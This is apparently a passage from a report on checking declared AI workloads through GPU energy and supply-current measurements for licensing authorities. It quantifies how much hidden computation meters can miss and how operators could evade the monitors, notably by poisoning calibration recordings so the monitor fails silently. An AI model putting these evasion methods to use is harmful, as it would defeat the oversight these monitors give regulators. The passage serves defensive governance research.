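Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, Δ*P* is the width of the overhead range, and *F* is the peak rate in the declared format. The factor *γ*, here 2, is how many times faster the hidden format runs. With the measured values, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2(1 − *h*).

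| Share of the peak used by declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

As declared work increases, the energy limit rises because there is more uncertainty about how much energy that work needed, and the capacity limit falls because less time is left. The prover chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier can rely only on the worst case. Ordinary inference comes close to the worst case, since the rack in the earlier example used 40 per cent of its peak.

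For a licensing authority, 1.16 is a very weak limit. On a single A100, it allows enough arithmetic for more than three mouse emulations, or for about 18,000 copies of the 1 GB language model, each producing ten tokens a second. Nearly all of those copies would not fit in memory, but the verifier can't tell from a power reading how much memory is free.

The overhead also limits the search for undeclared chips. Across 100 A100s, an uncertainty of 41 watts per chip adds up to 4.1 kilowatts, enough to run five H100s at their maximum of 700 watts each.

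### How much a real schedule could hide

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit on what a cheat could hide. The true maximum may be lower, because the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work may not all be able to use the fewest resources at the same time. The limit is also based on published peak rates. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues actually reached, it would be 0.91.

To test how much of this a cheat could use, they built pairs of runs with the same total energy. In the honest run, an A100 did the declared work on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same amount of declared work on data that takes less energy to process and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. A cheating run passed if it used no more energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the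 processor's declared-format capacity, with declared work at 21.6 per cent of the peak. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.72 at that point.

The hidden operations in these runs used 0.54 picojoules each. In another experiment, layers of a real language model running on real text needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy used for the 0.41 would be enough for only about 0.09. The constructed schedule proves that the meter can miss many operations, but not that so many of them could do useful work.

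### Why the limit is zero on a full machine

When the declared work takes 100 per cent of the peak, the formula allows no hidden work, but only because of the capacity limit. From the energy measurement alone, the verifier couldn't rule out 2.39 machines' worth of hidden operations. The power reading therefore doesn't show that the machine is full. The verifier has to establish that separately, with proof that the declared work ran on this machine and a reliable value for its peak rate.

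An understated peak would undermine the result. Suppose an A100 had all 128 of its multiprocessors active instead of 108. Declared work that seemed to take all of its time would take only 84 per cent of it. In the remaining time, the processor could do hidden 8-bit work equal to 0.37 of its declared capacity, and the energy limit wouldn't rule it out. The same problem would arise if the prover had obtained the declared results from another machine or a faster algorithm.

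A machine running only declared work can't reach the published peak in practice either. Kimpson and colleagues' matrix multiplications, which are close to ideal for a GPU, reached 247 of the published 312 trillion operations a second. If a declared program ran at that speed without interruption, the formula would still allow hidden work of 0.42.

### Narrowing the limit

The verifier can lower the limit if it knows more than the declared format or assumes more about the hidden work. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

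| Added knowledge or assumption | What changes | Largest hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| The declared format | Declared operations cost 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work at a known clock speed | The range shrinks to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles the tested language-model layers | Hidden operations cost at least 2.53 picojoules instead of 0.51 | 0.071 |
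| The processor was in use throughout | The overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-execution lets the verifier run the same data on its own hardware and measure the energy used, so the prover can no longer overstate how much energy the work needs. The 0.05 picojoules allow for differences between the two parties' hardware. Kimpson and colleagues assumed this value, guided by measurements of three further A100s, which agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as might happen with another manufacturer's hardware, the limit would be about 0.54.

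The verifier must also know the prover's clock speed, because changing the clock and voltage can alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the clock speed is unknown, re-execution leaves the limit at about 1. The processor could report its clock speed through a secure channel, the operator could agree to fix it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready for use.

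The assumption about hidden work suits a hidden language model better than a brain emulation, whose arithmetic may be quite different. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two versions of one layer and don't claim that all useful work is as demanding. Even with every restriction in place, 0.059 of an A100 could do enough arithmetic for about 900 copies of the 1 GB model. Roughly 70 per cent of this slack comes from the uncertain overhead. If a trusted device measured the overhead directly, the limit would fall to 0.030 of an A100.

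All these figures come from one type of processor and its built-in energy counter. An external meter would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the overhead range. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the clock speed on the rented hardware, so the true range of energy use may be wider too. They give no formula for a whole data centre, where the prover can also choose how to spread the declared work over many processors.

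### Recognising work by its pattern

A power trace shows the rhythm of the work as well as the total energy used. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter at the entrance to a data centre and detected this rhythm in at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector. This variation hid training in at most 73 per cent of five-minute observations, and over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, it also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result. A hidden mind that only answers questions would have no such rhythm. An emulation that updated all its neurons in step might, but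 the simulations didn't include one.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 930 five-second recordings of the supply current of a single H200 processor. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on undisguised work, but it caught only 48 to 88 per cent of training that mixed small updates into decoy inference. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during each update raised that share. A licensing authority could not train such a classifier on every possible digital mind, because nobody has the recordings.

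*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method that needs only recordings of the declared work. A coil around the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. For every five seconds of current, software calculated 25 features, such as how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies, and measured how unusual they were compared with those of the declared work.

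The method trains its software to recognise declared work using one set of recordings. It uses a separate set to choose the threshold, so that 5 per cent of the declared windows in that set exceed it. An alarm starts when at least three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

With complete recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training for each of five disguises, including running the training alongside the declared program. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text-generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

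The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a rack of 100 processors would have about 11 an hour. The true rate for busy processors is very uncertain, because less than half an hour of the test day was declared text generation and the rest was idle time. The data are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour on each busy processor.

### When the monitor fails silently

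If a declared activity is missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly. When neither set included idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle period. The monitor is then useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

The verifier won't notice the failure if the missing activity is absent from the first set but present in the second. Software that had learned only text generation scored idle time as very unusual. Including idle time in the second set therefore raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, and hidden training stayed below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and every window of co-located training, but it raised no false alarms on the declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

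A dishonest operator can make the monitor fail silently by training a model while the verifier makes its recordings. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 that set the threshold hid one co-located run completely. The verifier can test the monitor with known training. This would have exposed the failure caused by idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of the known training. But after the 90 seconds of training were added, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the co-located run. The training used in the test therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden program does.

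For a licensing authority, the hardest case would be a hidden language model that generates text beside a declared one. The study tested hidden training and non-AI programs but not hidden inference, which could look much more like the declared work. Even with hidden training, the co-located run closest to declared work scored 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629. If a hidden model were already running when the verifier recorded the normal pattern, the current drawn by that model would become part of the pattern.
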